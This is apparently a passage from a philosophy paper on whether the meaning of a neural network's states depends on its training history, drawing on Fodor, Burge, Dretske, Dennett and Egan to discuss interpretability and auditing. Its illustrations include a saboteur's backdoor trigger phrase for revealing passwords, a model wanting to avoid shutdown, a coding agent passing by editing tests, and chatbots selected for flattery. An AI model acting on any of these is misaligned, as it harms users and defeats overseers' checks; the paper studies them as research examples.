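Fodor, unlike Stich, expects content to survive this policy. Suppose John wants to meet a certain girl who lives next door, but he thinks she is in Latvia. If we knew only which girl he wants to meet, we would expect him to go next door, so knowing how he thinks of her gives a better prediction. Fodor concludes that the way a person represents something causes the behaviour, and he speculates that any difference in content that matters to behaviour comes with a difference in the form of the representation. An inspector could in principle find that difference in form.

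He grants that a thinker's place in the world helps to fix what a thought is about. But he doubts that we will ever have a science of how it does so, because that science would have to wait until all the others had finished describing the things people think about. This is a less convincing reason for ignoring a neural network's history, since its developers can record every example they train it on.

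### Screening off

*Individualism, Causal Powers, Explanation* summarises Stich's position as the view that facts about an individual's history matter to psychology only so far as they influence the individual's internal physical states. For a network, this means that history influences behaviour only through the weights.

Let W be the weights, X the complete input, H the training history and B the output. A sampling procedure picks each token from the probabilities that the network computes, usually with the help of a random number U. If developers hold the software and the sampling procedure fixed, B depends only on W, X and U. The random number has nothing to do with how anyone trained the model. So once W and X are given, H adds no information:

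P(B | W, X, H) = P(B | W, X)

In the language of probability, W and X together screen off H from B. This means that training influences the output only through the finished weights. Training still matters, because it produced W.

The result extends from one token to a long task. Suppose two copies of a model with identical weights work as agents, reading web pages and running commands, and each action affects what they read next. If they work in the same environment, where the same action has the same chance of getting each response, they have the same probabilities for their first action, for the response to it, for their second action given that response, and so on. Multiplying these probabilities shows that every possible sequence of events has the same probability for both copies. If one copy has a 2% chance of deleting a company's files, the other does too, even if one came from a saboteur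 and the other from a careful laboratory.

Twin Earth differences in content don't alter this. If two identical agents, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, set out to poison a town's supply of what they call "water", one has a goal about H2O and the other has a goal about XYZ. Safety teams on both planets would face the same emergency, and neither would stop to ask which liquid the goal was about.

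The equation does require the inputs to be the same, and a model's past can help to predict its inputs. Suppose a saboteur trains a model to reveal passwords when it reads a certain nonsense phrase, and a second developer arrives at exactly the same weights by accident. Each copy would respond to the phrase in the same way. But the saboteur knows the phrase and intends to send it, whereas nobody knows that it works on the second copy. If we don't hold the input fixed, we have to average over the inputs each copy is likely to receive:

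P(B | W, H) = Σₓ P(B | W, X = x) · P(X = x | W, H)

The two copies are equally dangerous in the same situation, but their histories may make one much more likely to encounter a situation where that danger arises.

Models still being trained raise a smaller complication. Many training algorithms keep running averages of past corrections and use them to help determine the next change to the weights. Two networks with the same weights but different averages could therefore diverge under further training. These averages are a trace of history outside the weights, but they are also part of the training software's present state, and someone could inspect them there.

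### Chalmers's three replies

If externalism is true, the builder of a thought logger can't work out from screening off what to write in the log. Chalmers considers this objection and offers three replies.

The simplest option is to give the interpreter facts about the environment as well as the system. Chalmers thinks this is difficult because it isn't obvious in advance how to specify an environment, and some relevant facts may be unknown. History should be easier to add, because he already lists it among the computational facts an interpreter may use. His framework therefore doesn't depend on the present state being enough. A log of training files is also better defined than "the environment", although it may omit what the labellers were trying to mark.

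His second reply is to restrict the log to narrow content. Chalmers has argued elsewhere that all mental states have narrow content as well as wide, and he thinks the narrow kind may serve many of the purposes of interpretability. Stich would ask why we should call it content. Brian Loar gave a helpful answer, which Frances Egan (1991) discusses in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*. Suppose we found a diary without knowing whether its author lived on Earth or Twin Earth, and one entry said that there would be no swimming that day because the water was too rough. We would understand why the author stayed on the beach, and learning the chemical formula of the sea would add nothing to the explanation. Loar thinks the explanation works because we grasp how the author conceives of things, which he identifies with the way the belief interacts with other beliefs, with perception and with behaviour.

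The third reply combines the other two. The interpreter uses facts about the environment when they are available and otherwise gives a fairly narrow description. For example, the log might contain "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". Chalmers thinks such descriptions usually lose little explanatory power.

This works well for Oscar and his double, who both have many other beliefs about the liquid, so the description captures something each of them thinks. It works less well for simple systems. The classifier in the wolf-and-snow example has no other states to build a description of wolves from. The most an interpreter can get from its weights is "fur or snow, and more confidently both". A large language model is more like Oscar, since it can produce pages about bridges or capitals. But an interpreter who describes the Golden Gate entry as "the red bridge in San Francisco" has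 assumed what the model's states for "red" and "San Francisco" are about. The descriptions can't all depend on other descriptions, and Loar's network of interactions may not be enough to fix what any of them refers to.

A description that predicts a model's answer can hide whether the answer is wrong. "The city that most texts give as Poland's capital" describes the state behind "Warsaw" accurately enough to predict the answer. But if the government moved to Kraków, "Warsaw" would still count as correct under that description, because most texts would still name it. This doesn't matter for prediction, but a developer who relied on the description would see no need to correct the model.

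### Burge and the two answering machines

Tyler Burge rejected the idea that psychology should ignore everything outside the individual. In his best-known example, from *Individualism and the mental* (1979), a man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only the joints. Burge then supposes that the same man, with the same physical history, had grown up in a community that used "arthritis" for ailments of the thigh as well. There the man would say the same words, but his belief would be about a different class of ailments and might be true. Since the man's physical history is the same in both versions, the example shows more directly that content depends on a community than that it depends on a history.

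Fodor replied in 1987 with an argument about a dime, which Egan examines. He calls every particle in the universe an H-particle when his dime is heads up and a T-particle when it is tails up. Turning over the dime converts every particle from one kind to the other, but physicists have no reason to track the change because it doesn't affect what any particle can cause. Fodor thinks psychologists have no more reason to distinguish Oscar's belief from his double's. He argues that sciences classify things by their causal powers and that the two beliefs have the same causal powers, so a scientific psychology should count them as the same belief.

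But sciences often sort things by their origins. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rocks by how they formed. If creatures evolved tomorrow that matched the extinct pterodactyl in everything but ancestry, biologists would count them as a new species. In a passage Egan quotes, Burge writes, "Causation is local." He means that the past and the surroundings don't act directly on neurons, but scientists may still need to mention them to say what kind of state the neurons are in.

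Egan adds the example of a company that sells single people an answering machine with the greeting "I love you. Please leave a message." The company sells a physically identical machine to the Isle of View Hotel, where the same sound announces the hotel's name. The machines have exactly the same causal powers, but a linguist would say that they produce different messages.

The example shows that the screening-off argument depends on how B, the behaviour, is described. If B is a sound or a string of tokens, W and X screen off history. But B might be "gives a wrong answer". If a model's training history helps set the standard for its answers, two identical copies with different histories can have the same probability of producing "Warsaw" and different probabilities of making a mistake. The argument therefore can't refute the historical view of content, because its conclusion that history adds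 nothing to predictions of behaviour holds only when the description of the behaviour doesn't depend on history.

Most of the harms that worry safety researchers, such as password theft, can be described without reference to the model's history. Lying is harder to describe this way because a liar says something they believe is false, so whether a model is lying depends on what its states represent. If meaning depends on history, one of two identical copies could conceivably be lying while the other was not. But both would mislead the user equally, and a developer trying to protect users could treat them alike.

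Egan thinks Fodor's dime example fails to prove that psychology must ignore the outside world. In her view, H-particles are a problem because they explain nothing that ordinary physics didn't already explain. Psychology should ignore wide content too if it explained nothing more, but whether it does depends on the particular theory.

Burge's main example was David Marr's theory of vision. Marr wanted to explain how the brain works out three-dimensional shapes from flat images on the retina, even though any image could have come from many different shapes. He proposed that the visual system has assumptions about the world built into it. One, due to Shimon Ullman, is that if moving points in an image could be parts of a single rigid object, they are. Such assumptions succeed because they are usually true. Burge imagines a world with different objects or different laws of optics, in which something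 else regularly produces the same patterns in the same eyes and brain. He holds that the visual states there would carry different information and represent different things.

Egan denies that Marr's theory needs contents of this kind. According to *Content, Computation and Externalism*, most philosophers likewise deny that content helps to determine which computation a system performs. They can deny this without thinking that content is narrow, because a visual state could represent an edge partly because of what is outside the head even if an account of the computation leaves the edge out. *In Defense of Narrow Mindedness*, which argues against externalism, describes it as the ascendant view. Egan concludes that psychology doesn't have to be individualistic but most likely will be, given what it aims to explain.

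### What the past explains

Fred Dretske agreed that content is worth positing only if it explains something. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he mentions a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. She may be singing meaningful words, but their meaning has nothing to do with why the glass breaks. Dretske wanted to show that what beliefs mean, by contrast, makes a difference to what people do.

Dretske separated two kinds of cause. When a room cools, a thermostat turns on the furnace. The drop in temperature is the *triggering* cause, which explains why the furnace came on at that moment. The *structuring* cause is the electrician's wiring of the thermostat, which explains why a drop in temperature turns on the furnace rather than some other device. In animals, learning can be the structuring cause. A jay eats a monarch butterfly, vomits, and from then on avoids butterflies with that pattern.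 The sight of the pattern triggers each refusal, but the jay's internal state came to control refusals because it carried information about butterflies that make the jay sick. On Dretske's account, what the state indicates therefore explains why the jay behaves as it does.

In a neural network, the prompt is the trigger and training is the structuring cause. An empty snowfield triggers a score of 0.62 in the classifier whose weights of 0.5 and 0.5 came from separate pictures of fur and of snow. Snow has this effect because the classifier was trained on a snowy picture with a positive label. In the other history, which leads to the same weights, snow has this effect because it happened to be in the same picture as fur, so the same score has a different explanation.

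An obvious reply is that Dretske has explained the wiring and not the behaviour. Once the wires or the weights are in place, the past has no further effect, and the furnace comes on whether or not the electrician is still alive. This reply is correct for prediction, and Dretske's distinction doesn't affect the screening-off equation. But knowing W is not enough for developers who also want to avoid building the same fault into the next model, because they need to know which part of training to change. If the snow weight came from a stray mislabelled picture of snow, they can remove the picture, but if it came from wolves standing in snow, they need pictures of wolves in other places.

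Shea keeps content wide for a different reason. He thinks content explains why behaviour *succeeds*, while an account of the internal mechanism explains only why the body moves. A rat may reach the same food from several starting points by different sequences of steps. A complete account of its neurons and muscles would predict every step without showing why all these sequences end at the food. They do so because cells in the rat's hippocampus match the layout of the maze, and when the match breaks down, the rat goes wrong. Marr's theory has a similar structure. As Peter Morton notes in *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument From Success* (1988), it appeals to regularities in the physical environment to explain how the visual system finds the shape and location of things.

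Shea is surely right that we can't explain the rat's success by looking only inside it. But the facts that explain this success are mostly present ones, such as the current match between the rat's cells and the maze. An exact replica of the rat, made this morning and put in the same maze, would reach the food just as reliably and by the same means. History enters Shea's account through the task functions that make reaching food count as success. The replica also warms the floor and sheds hair, and nothing in its physical movements makes reaching the food, rather than these other effects, count as success. So the argument from success strongly supports the view that content involves the outside world. It gives weaker support to the view that content involves the past, and only if nothing about the replica's present situation could determine what counts as success.

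### An auditor with partial knowledge

All the results about screening off assume that we know W. An auditor, someone who examines a model for faults or dangers, usually knows a good deal less. Let K be what the auditor knows. Many different sets of weights may be compatible with K, and the best available prediction averages over them:

P(B | K, X, H) = Σ_w P(B | W = w, X) · P(W = w | K, X, H)

For any given w, history is still irrelevant to the output, but it can affect how likely each w is. If it does, P(B | K, X, H) can differ from P(B | K, X), even though H influences B only through W.

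Suppose an auditor can't see the fur-and-snow classifier's weights and knows only that it gives 0.73 to a picture with both fur and snow. The auditor can infer that the two weights add up to 1. Suppose also that there are only three possible histories, each consisting of one training step from zero weights on one positive picture. The picture might have shown both fur and snow, with a learning rate of 1. Or it might have shown fur alone or snow alone, with a learning rate of 2, which moves that feature's weight from 0 to 1. The auditor thinks the three histories are equally likely and wants to know whether the classifier will say "yes" (a score above 0.5) to an empty snowfield.

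| Training picture | Fur weight | Snow weight | Score for fur and snow | Score for snow alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur and snow | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62, "yes" |
| Fur alone | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.50, "no" |
| Snow alone | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73, "yes" |

Without the training record, the auditor should put the probability of "yes" at two in three. If the record shows that the picture had only fur, the probability falls to zero. If the auditor could read the two weights, the record would make no difference.

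People who audit a language model may have all its weights and still not know everything it would do. They can find out how it responds to any one prompt by running it, without knowing its history, but they can't run every prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens. No one can yet tell from a large model's weights which of those prompts would lead it to do harm. Chalmers thinks we can have near-full knowledge of the algorithmic facts about an AI system, but he notes that this has a limit in principle, because no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. In practice, auditors run out of time and computing power long before they reach that limit. A training record can suggest which few thousand prompts to try first, but experiments have to show how much it improves on other methods.

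The parts of history that are useful as evidence need not be the parts that philosophers think determine content. The two labellers described earlier used the same pictures and labels, one to mark wolves and the other to mark snow. Learning that the labeller meant to mark wolves helps an auditor who knows nothing about the pictures, because it suggests what they were like. But once the auditor has the pictures, the labels and the learning rate, the labeller's purpose adds nothing to any prediction, since the auditor can already calculate the weights. Yet on some versions of the historical view, that purpose is what makes the classifier's output mean "wolf". Training records will also become less useful as evidence as interpretability improves, and would have no value as evidence to an auditor who understood the weights completely.

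## The case for grounding content in present function or in the interpreter's purposes

On the historical view, the labeller's purpose supplies a standard for the classifier's mistakes. Some philosophers instead look for such a standard in the pressures acting on a system now, and others in the purposes of whoever is interpreting it. On either proposal, Swampman could have thoughts about the house he walks into, even though he has never seen a house before.

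### Functions without a past

Rosa Cao makes the first proposal in *Can Swampmodels have Inner Representations?*, whose title refers to the machine counterparts of Swampman. Neuroscientists and psychologists routinely attribute representations to brains without mentioning how those brains evolved. Cao takes this as a sign that we want a synchronic concept of representation, one that concerns how a system works now and not how it came about.

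Cao says that a trait's function is what it is "under selection pressure to do", whatever its origins, whereas in teleosemantics it depends on what past selection favoured. She thinks that the forces that pushed a species along its evolutionary path mattered, not the particular path it took. Biologists picture these forces as a landscape in which each location is a possible version of the organism, and the height of the ground is how well that version would survive and reproduce. Selection tends to push a population uphill and keep it near a peak. Cao admits that exceptions may outnumber the cases that fit this picture, but her account requires only that the fitting cases be common.

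Swampman's heart has no ancestors, but he would be in danger if it pumped less well and unharmed if it thumped more quietly. So there is pressure on the pumping and not on the noise. Cao thinks the same reasoning applies to learning and to neural networks. The loss (the measure of error that training reduces) takes the place of fitness, and the training algorithm takes the place of survival and reproduction. A network that nobody trained could then have functions because of where it lies in the loss landscape.

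Sebastián (2017), in *Functions and mental representation*, also concludes that representation needs a non-historical notion of function, but he starts from a more realistic case than Swampman. He describes how present-day genetic engineering could produce human-like individuals who are not products of natural selection in the sense that historical theories require.

### Which loss is acting on a finished model?

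The loss acts on a model's weights at every step of training, but not after developers stop training and release the model. Nobody should accept that a function requires current pressure of this kind, because a chatbot's states would then lose their content on the day training stopped and regain it if training resumed.

The last loss that acted on the weights is a sensible choice, but it is a fact about the past, which the proposal was supposed to do without. We can't single out the loss the weights would face if training resumed, because developers could train the same weights on more text, on people's ratings of answers, or on spotting credit card fraud. Looking for a loss that the weights already minimise doesn't help either, because every set of weights minimises some loss. One example is the squared distance from those weights, which is zero only at the weights themselves.

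The fur-and-snow classifier shows why the weights can't pick out the loss. Take the version with weights of 0.5 and 0.5, which gives a score of 0.62 to fur alone and to snow alone. Now resume training at a learning rate of 1, with one picture of each kind. The changes depend on who is labelling:

| Present labeller | Label for fur alone | Label for snow alone | Change in fur weight | Change in snow weight |
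|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks wolves | Yes | No | +0.38 | −0.62 |
| Marks snow | No | Yes | −0.62 | +0.38 |

The two labellers put opposite pressures on the same weights. But if every new picture contained both fur and snow, they would exert the same pressure, and the present loss would distinguish wolves from snow no better than the old one did. To distinguish them, we would have to count the labels each person *would* give to pictures they haven't seen.

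Selection still operates among finished models, but it acts on each model as a whole. An adult animal's genes hardly change either, yet selection acts on its population. Companies withdraw models that do badly, users switch to rivals, and developers build the next version from the one people liked. So perhaps a released chatbot's functions are whatever it does that keeps it in use. This is probably the best way to apply the proposal to finished models, but if users stay with chatbots that flatter them, selection favours flattery. The function of an answer could then shift from being true to being pleasant without any change in the weights.

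Not every stabilising process can ground content. If a disk fault corrupted one of a model's weights, an engineer would restore it from a backup, so the backup helps keep the weights stable. But it preserves the model's mistakes as accurately as its skills, so we can't use it to work out which of them the model is supposed to have.

Synchronic functions make content depend on present surroundings instead of history. Cao acknowledges this for organisms, saying that facts about the environment fix the fitness landscape at any moment, much as electrical sources fix an electromagnetic field. Davidson and Swampman would have the same functions if they lived in the same town, as she wants. But two identical networks under different losses would have different functions. Søgaard's imaginary model, which the feedback stage leaves unchanged, would acquire its new function when the developers switched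 losses, before any ratings arrived. Anyone who finds it absurd that identical models could differ in meaning because of their pasts should find this at least as strange.

### Structure that looks optimized

Perhaps we can tell from a model's weights alone what they are for. Something is *historically* optimized if a process such as natural selection or training actually shaped it towards a goal. It is *structurally* optimized if we can predict a lot about it by supposing that it was shaped towards a goal, whether or not it was. Swampman is structurally optimized from the start, because we can predict much of his anatomy by assuming that his organs keep him alive.

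In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John try to make the structural idea precise. Ramana thinks evolution explains how anything as unlikely as a heart came to exist, but not what about a heart gives it a function. John suggests an answer based on compression, using the shortest computer program that would reproduce an object's full description. For some objects, this program has the form "find whatever scores highest on this objective, subject to these constraints". If that saves many bits compared with programs of other forms, John says the object is well modelled as having been optimized for the objective. He would say this of a pile of driftwood whose pieces fit together into a perfect sphere, even if the pile washed up by chance.

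His other example is a network trained to play Go. Instead of sending someone all the weights, you could describe the layers and the loss, then add a correction for what that description leaves out. Steve objects that a rock also compresses very well, given the laws of physics and the conditions in which it formed, yet a rock has no function. John replies that what matters is how much an objective helps with compression, given what we already know. Steve points out that function then depends partly on the observer.

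Go is also a favourable example, because its rules fit on a page. A language model's pretraining loss is defined by the text it has to predict, which usually takes up far more space than the weights. A program that had to contain all that text wouldn't compress anything, so the text would have to be part of what we already know. We would then need a large part of the training record before we could see what the weights were optimized for. Compression also can't decide between "trained to detect wolves" and "trained to detect snow" as descriptions of the classifier, because they are equally short and fit its weights equally well.

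The structural reading also implies that accidental patterns can have meaning. Space is so vast that drifting dust may somewhere, at some moment, form the shape "1+1=2". On the historical reading this means nothing, because nothing arranged the dust to express anything. On the structural reading it's hard to deny that it means something, since the hypothesis that somebody wrote it predicts the grains' positions far better than chance does. Chance is the better hypothesis about dust in general, but if we may consider Swampman individually, we may do the same for one patch of dust at one moment. Some people who favour the structural reading accept this implication.

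A better response is that the dust has no system that produces states and no system that uses them. A frog has both. Its visual system produces states that track flies, and its motor system uses those states to aim the tongue. The content belongs to the state that stands between the producer and the consumer. A passing astronaut could read the message in the dust, but the meaning would come from the astronaut's mind. Swampman, by contrast, has both systems, complete, from his first moment, although no process ever optimized them.

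Trained networks contain many producers and consumers, because later layers use what earlier layers compute. But if the right arrangement of producers and consumers is enough for content, optimization only explains how such arrangements usually come about. The theory then becomes a version of the view that the present state is enough, rather than a theory of present function. It also doesn't settle which consumer matters, since dozens of later components may use the same activation in different ways. With a historical theory, we can at least ask which of those uses training rewarded.

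### A vending machine in Panama

All these theories assume that there is a fact about what a state really means. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality*, Daniel Dennett argues that often there isn't. His example is the "two-bitser", a device that accepts quarters in an American soft-drink machine. A quarter puts the device into a physical state, Q, which we could read as "this is a genuine US quarter". It sometimes makes mistakes, either by rejecting a good quarter or by entering Q in response to a slug (a worthless metal disc).

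Dennett thinks the coin detector counts as a quarter-detector that slugs can fool, rather than a quarter-or-slug detector that is working perfectly, only because of the shared intentions of the people who design, build, own and use it. He then supposes that someone installs the same device in Panama, where the quarter-balboa has a different design stamped on it but the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as a US quarter. The device responds to every coin exactly as before, but the quarter-balboa is now the right coin and a US quarter counts as a slug.

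The same could happen to the fur-and-snow classifier. Suppose a wildlife service uses it to find wolves, and a ski resort then copies it to check whether the slopes have snow. If the classifier answers "yes" to an empty snowfield, that answer is wrong for the wildlife service but correct for the resort.

For Dennett, no further investigation would show what the classifier *really* detects. He thinks its origins are relevant. The fact that somebody built the two-bitser to detect quarters "licenses a certain way of speaking", but it doesn't reveal a deeper truth about state Q that would override the machine's use in Panama.

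Dennett applies the same rules to people. Imagine a tribe that uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, and the only such gas its members have met so far is methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, and they call that "glug" too. Nothing in their past behaviour or present dispositions settles whether this is a mistake, because the word could have meant methane or any gas of that general kind. Putnam would look to the kind of gas they had been dealing with, as he does with water in 1750. Dennett replies that methane and the wider family of gases are both natural kinds, so this doesn't settle which one the word meant. Once the tribe learns chemistry, they will have to choose one meaning, but he doubts that there was a fact about it beforehand.

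This also threatens the historical view, because selection histories need interpreting too. There is no statement of what a trait was selected for. When more than one account of a trait's function has good support, Dennett concludes that "there is no fact of the matter". In the dialogue with Ramana and John, Steve uses wings as an example. Early wings may have helped an animal balance or gather seeds before they helped it glide, and he sees no deep fact about when gliding became their function.

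Dennett's argument applies only where several interpretations of a state have good support, so it covers less than his slogans suggest. Most interpretations have no support, such as reading state Q as a report on the price of fish. For many states in a network, there may be only one interpretation worth defending.

### Egan's gloss

Frances Egan denied that Marr's theory of vision needs content that depends on the outside world, and has since developed a more general view. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan holds that no special relation connects a mental state to what it is about, and that the same kind of state could have had a different content or none. On this view, scientists who say that a state represents an edge are adding a gloss, an informal description that serves some purpose, to a theory that could do without it.

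Egan thinks only part of such a theory is a gloss. The theory specifies the mathematical function a system computes and the mechanism that computes it. It also includes what she calls an ecological component, facts about the system's normal environment such as reliable correlations between its internal states and things outside it. These facts explain why computing that function lets the system succeed at its task. Shea used content to explain that success, but Egan thinks the correlations already explain it.

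The Othello network illustrates how Egan's account would apply to interpretability. The mechanism includes a pattern of activation and its effect on the choice of moves. The ecological fact is that the pattern correlates with a black piece on e4. The gloss is "The network believes that e4 is black." Interpreters would use it mainly to sort the network's runs into accurate and mistaken ones, and Egan thinks nothing is accurate or mistaken except relative to some gloss.

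The choice of gloss depends on what the scientist wants to explain. The same state in a frog correlates with flies, food and small dark moving things. Egan would choose "fly" to explain the frog's place in its habitat, "food" to explain how the state helps it survive, and "small dark moving thing" to explain how the mechanism works.

In the comments on Egan's post, a reader objects that a scientist who studies a "prey-catching mechanism" has already interpreted the frog, since the same processes can also be described purely as chemistry. Egan replies that scientists do start from a capacity described in terms of meaning, but their final explanation need not use those terms. This seems right, though it makes the mathematics look less independent of our interests than she would like. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, raises a related worry, that it may be indeterminate which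 computation a system performs. A standard example is a circuit that gives a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. It computes AND if high voltage stands for 1, and OR if high voltage stands for 0. This worry matters less for artificial networks, because their engineers have already fixed which number each physical state stands for.

Egan's view raises a different difficulty for interpretability. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, think her realism about vehicles fits badly with her pragmatism about content. Probing shows why one might think so. Researchers single out one of countless possible directions in a network's activations because it predicts a black piece on e4. If they had been interested in something else, they would have reported a different direction. Egan can answer that although their interests decided which direction they looked for, changing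 that direction altered the network's moves, whatever they called it.

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, is unpersuaded by the argument from frogs and toads, because our inability to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. The way the mechanism works and the environment it works in make some contents much more plausible than others. Orlandi also asks why a gloss about rain picks out the very state that makes someone take an umbrella, and suggests that the state really represents rain. Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, also defends the explanatory role of content against Egan.

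Orlandi is right that indeterminacy alone doesn't make content relative to interests. A content could be vague whatever our interests are, just as the boundary of a mountain is. The two-bitser supports relativity better, because its content is definite in each country but differs between them. But Egan and Dennett still have to show that the content of a frog's states varies in the same way, since frogs, unlike coin detectors, have their own interest in getting fed.

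### Swampman at the laboratory

A recent argument using Swampman supports the idea that scientists attribute content without relying on history. Historical theorists such as Millikan usually dismiss the case. They say that representation is a scientific kind whose members resemble one another because they share a history, and that Swampman's accidental resemblance to a human being doesn't make him a member. They conclude that we can learn nothing about real representations from him.

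But Swampman can be useful even if it isn't an example of representation. Biologists have learned what triggers a toad's hunting by showing it cardboard cut-outs, which aren't prey. The cut-outs lack some features of prey, so biologists can test whether the toad's behaviour depends on those features. Swampman lacks a history, so the case can similarly test whether scientific *explanations* depend on history.

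Suppose Swampman, a physical duplicate of Davidson with no history, is sent to one neuroscience laboratory and Davidson to another. Neither team knows which of the two it has. Both use the same scans and memory tests, build the same models of navigation, and predict behaviour equally well. If the explanation works just as well for Swampman, it doesn't depend on Davidson's history.

The comparison is convincing about how scientists explain the way something works. It is less convincing about how they decide what counts as working properly, because both teams already know a lot about ordinary people. They assume that memory is supposed to be accurate and that walking into walls is a failure, and they apply those standards to a visitor who looks human. If the teams had an unfamiliar network and no record of its purpose, they might agree on every circuit and still disagree about which outputs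 were mistakes. Dennett and Egan would tell them to state what they wanted from the network and judge it by that.

### Whether there is a thought log to recover

If content is relative to an interpreter, it isn't clear what a thought logger should recover. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), a conference abstract, raises this objection to Chalmers's project. It places the project in the interpretivist tradition, which holds that a system's beliefs and desires are those the best interpretation assigns to it. Quine and Davidson argued that the evidence can support several incompatible interpretations equally well, even if we require each one to make the system rational. If so, there may be no single sequence of beliefs and goals to log, and the log will partly record choices the interpreter made before starting.

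The chess program's log lists a desire to win and a judgment that moving the queen to f8 will win. A rival log lists a desire to lose and a judgment that this move will lose. Both logs predict that the program will move the queen to f8.

This example is weaker than it looks, because a thought logger has access to more than the program's moves. Chalmers distinguishes Davidson's version of the task, which starts from behaviour alone, from David Lewis's, which starts from all the physical facts about a person and solves for the person's beliefs, desires and meanings. Thought logging is closer to Lewis's version. Suppose the program calculates several moves ahead and its internal record shows the opponent's king in checkmate. A defender of the rival log then has to explain why a program that can follow the rules so well thinks that checkmating the opponent loses the game. The defender can do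 so only by reinterpreting the program's other states as well, and each reinterpretation makes the log a worse theory.

That doesn't remove every tie, because someone could reinterpret all the states together so that the whole still fits, which was Quine's real worry. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretivism or find stricter constraints. A third option is to accept that some log entries will have more than one correct wording. This would be a serious defect if the log were meant to record the one true sequence of a system's thoughts, but less serious if it were meant to warn people and every correct wording gave the same warning.

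### What it would mean to say that a model wants something

According to Lederman and Mahowald (2024), interpretivists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. This doesn't require consciousness or much intelligence, so very simple creatures might qualify. Chalmers applies the same idea more cautiously in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributing "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to language models. A passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) defines quasi-belief the way interpretivists define belief. But Chalmers offers this only as a definition of a new word, so he can leave open whether quasi-beliefs are real beliefs.

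On this view, "the model wants to avoid shutdown" is a claim about a pattern in what the model does and would do. It implies that the model will tend to pick actions that keep it running, will try another route if someone blocks the first, and will stop taking those actions if they no longer work. An interpretability researcher could add that changing a particular internal state would make the pattern disappear. None of this depends on how the model acquired the tendency, so two identical copies in the same situation would, in this sense, want the same thing even if their histories differed.

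Finding the pattern is harder for language models than for animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can be fairly sure an animal wants to eat, flee, fight or mate, and can work out from its actions what it believes. A dog that creeps towards an unattended plate presumably believes there is food on it. With language models, researchers are unsure what the drives are, if there are any. In conversation, a model's only actions are its statements, so if it asserts something and later asserts the opposite, it may do nothing else that shows which one it believes. Models that act as software agents provide more evidence, because what they do can conflict with what they say.

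Two interpretations can fit an agent's record equally well and still differ about what it would do in other situations. Suppose one auditor says that a coding agent wants its programs to work, and another says that it wants them to pass the tests. If working programs have always passed and broken ones have always failed, the record supports both. But the interpretations differ on what the agent would do if it could pass by editing the tests. Its weights and instructions settle what it would do, or at least how likely it is to do it, even if nobody has checked. Dennett's conclusion that there is no fact of the matter should apply only to interpretations that tie in every situation. A safety team can ignore those ties because they make no difference to what the agent will do.

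*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes the attitude behind this as pragmatism, which treats two theories as equivalent for practical purposes if they support the same predictions and interventions. It also warns that pragmatism can become an excuse for vagueness if researchers claim success on easy tests and don't ask whether their explanation holds in new situations. How demanding the tests should be depends on what the explanation is for. As *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes, someone who wants to make a crude change to a model's behaviour can accept a coarser explanation than someone who wants to guarantee its performance. For example, "The model wants to be helpful" may be accurate enough for choosing a writing assistant but far too coarse for deciding whether to let the model run a power station.

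That is a reasonable kind of relativity, but it's open to abuse. A company might prefer to say that its model merely continues text, while a regulator says that the model wants to mislead its users. If each description serves its side's purposes, neither side may seem wrong. We can prevent this by making both sides predict what the model will do when nobody is checking its answers. If their predictions differ, one of the descriptions will fail. If they agree, the regulator has the same grounds for keeping the model off the market under either description.

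## Whether weights record the history that produced them

If a network's weights record how it was trained, an inspector could recover what its states mean even if meaning depends on history. The inspector would work out the history from the weights, and then the meaning from the history. Most of the evidence on whether this is possible comes from research on other questions, such as whether a company can prove that it has removed someone's data from a model.

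### Different data, same update

A training algorithm usually processes a small group of examples at a time, called a minibatch. For each example it computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight that shows how quickly the error on that example would rise if the weight rose. It averages these lists and moves the weights in the opposite direction:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · (1/b) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b)

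Here w(t) is the weights after t steps, η is the learning rate, b is the number of examples in the minibatch, and g₁ to g_b are their gradients.

Only the average gradient affects the weights. Suppose a model has one weight, and four pictures have gradients of 1, 5, 2 and 4. The first two average 3, and so do the last two. With a learning rate of 0.1, either pair lowers the weight by 0.3, so nobody could tell from the new weight which pair the algorithm used. In a real network, the averages would have to match for every weight at once, which is much harder to arrange.

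Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) apply this observation to machine unlearning in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. European law gives people a right to have their data deleted, and unlearning means removing the data's influence from a model that has already learned from it. Some researchers counted unlearning as successful if the weights ended up close to those of a model retrained without the data. Thudi and colleagues object that this closeness doesn't show that unlearning succeeded if the same weights can come from training with or without the data.

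The argument is about training logs, which list the weights at each step and the minibatch that the algorithm used next. An auditor can repeat each step and measure the distance between the result and the next weights in the log. The log is valid if this distance never exceeds a tolerance, ε. A *forging map* takes the logs that a dataset D can produce and replaces their minibatches with ones from another dataset, D′, while keeping the weights the same and the logs valid. If such a map exists, D′ forges D. Two datasets are forgeable if each forges the other.

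Thudi and colleagues prove that if two datasets, D and D′, are forgeable with zero error (ε = 0), then training on either one can reach exactly the same models, given the same starting weights. The forging map doesn't change the weights, so training on D′ can produce any model that training on D can, and the map in the other direction shows the converse.

The lemma doesn't say that any two real datasets are related like this. For that, Thudi and colleagues rely on large minibatches. If the gradients of single examples have a total variance of σ² around their mean, μ, the average of b of them has a variance of σ²/b. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in probability, then gives

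P(distance of the average from μ ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/(bε²)

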